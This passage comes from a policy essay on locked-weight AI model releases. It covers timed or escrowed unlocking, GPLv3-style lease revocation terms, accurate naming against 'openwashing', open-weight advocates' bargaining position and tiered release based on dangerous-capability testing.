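months. If $g$ is 6, unlocking after three months brings the date forward by three months, and unlocking after two years does not bring it forward at all.

Early unlocking gives attackers the same head start, so it also increases risk. Unlocking after a comparable open model is available adds little risk, and it still helps anyone who fine-tuned the locked model or wants to repeat a study that used it. A developer could therefore promise to publish the weights once an independent tester finds an open model with similar dangerous capabilities, or by a fixed date if none appears. The tester would have to compare those capabilities directly, because two models with the same average score can differ greatly at finding software vulnerabilities.

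After Apple dropped its adapters, advocates would have good reason to doubt a developer that only promised to publish its weights later. An escrow body with instructions to publish them on a set date would be more convincing. But publication is irreversible, so a developer would want the right to postpone it if new evidence of danger appeared. Someone outside the company would need to decide whether the evidence justified a delay, or the developer could keep postponing.

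Publishing the grounds for revocation would ease some of the fear of arbitrary power. GPLv3 offers a useful procedure. Any violation of version 2 ended a person's rights automatically and permanently, but version 3 restores the rights of people who stop a violation unless a copyright holder contacts them within 60 days. First-time violators who receive a notice can still recover their rights by correcting the problem within 30 days. A lease could similarly keep renewing while an accused customer fixes the violation.

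Thirty days is far too long if a customer is using the model to attack a power grid, so the developer would need an emergency exception with a prompt appeal. Recall for a flaw is harder to justify to the FSF, since the customer has done nothing wrong. The developer could soften the recall by delivering a corrected version before the old one stops. Government orders are harder still, because no company can promise to disobey the law. The most it can do is promise to announce an order where the law allows, and design its leases so that it cannot stop copies already running.

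Guaranteed fine-tuning and research access would matter most to businesses and universities. The guarantee should cover categories of work, because if each change needed approval, the developer could still refuse it. It should also last as long as the model does. These terms would not satisfy the Free Software Foundation or the Open Source Initiative, but they would give most users less reason to care about either body's objections.

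The easiest condition for a developer to meet is to name its product accurately. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* gives "openwashing", the practice of calling systems open source despite restrictive licences, as one reason for having a definition. OML's "open-access" label invites the same complaint. A developer that called its product "locked weights, permanent key" or "locked weights, 30-day lease" would lose only some unearned goodwill. Open-source bodies would still reject the product, but they would have less reason to campaign against it.

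### Why advocates may refuse to bargain

Advocates may have little use for these terms, because they may not need anything that only the developer can give them. They can often download a rival model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) traces the July letter to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that had come close to the best American models. Hugging Face's security team could switch to GLM-5.2 in July without negotiating with anyone. A business that can get all five permissions by paying only for computing has little reason to pay a developer for two or three of them.

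The rival models also weaken the safety case for a lock. If an attacker can download another model with the same dangerous capabilities, locking this one mostly inconveniences honest users.

However, this bargaining position could weaken quickly, because it depends on other developers continuing to publish weights, and none of them has to. In a statement published on July 27, 2026, Anthropic cited reports that some American officials were considering a ban on US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed such a ban. If one passed, an American bank would have to choose among American models, which the ATOM Project had already described as often smaller and under stricter licences. A sealed frontier model might then look much better. Advocates who expect this have a reason to negotiate terms now, while they can still refuse.

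Competing open models also matter less when a locked model is well ahead. A security team that needs the best available tool may choose a locked copy of that model over a weaker one whose weights it can read, then stop paying when an open model catches up. Many other customers will probably do the same.

### Tiered release at high capability

Refusing every lock is hardest to defend for models that could help someone kill large numbers of people. Under tiered release, developers would publish the weights of models that pass tests for dangerous abilities, lock or restrict those that raise moderate concerns, and keep the most dangerous on their own servers.

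Amodei's statement supports part of this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and proposes mandatory testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He does not propose a locked tier. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders, using biology as his main example. A capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence could take years.

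The signatories prefer "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That might work for many cyberattacks, since defenders can repair software and, as the Hugging Face case shows, need capable models too. But the first demonstrated harm from an engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe itself. Testing models before release is the obvious way to get evidence before harm occurs, and the two sides could probably agree on testing more easily than on what should happen when a model fails.

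Critics see a commercial motive in Anthropic's caution. The Next Web quotes one who says that open weights compete with the company's economic strategy. He may be right, but NVIDIA also sells more processors when more people run their own models, so motives don't show which side is right. A fair system would use independent testers and apply the same thresholds to a company's rivals as to its own products.

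The locked tier would belong between closed models and full open release. It is a poor choice for a model that could help start a pandemic, because a single broken lock would be enough to allow that. It makes more sense for a model that could cause serious but limited damage, where a few months' delay gives defenders time to prepare. Such a model should move to full release when defences improve or open rivals catch up, and the rules for that move should be public before anyone buys a copy. Without those rules, models could stay locked after the reason for locking them has gone, and open-weight advocates would be right to oppose the tier.
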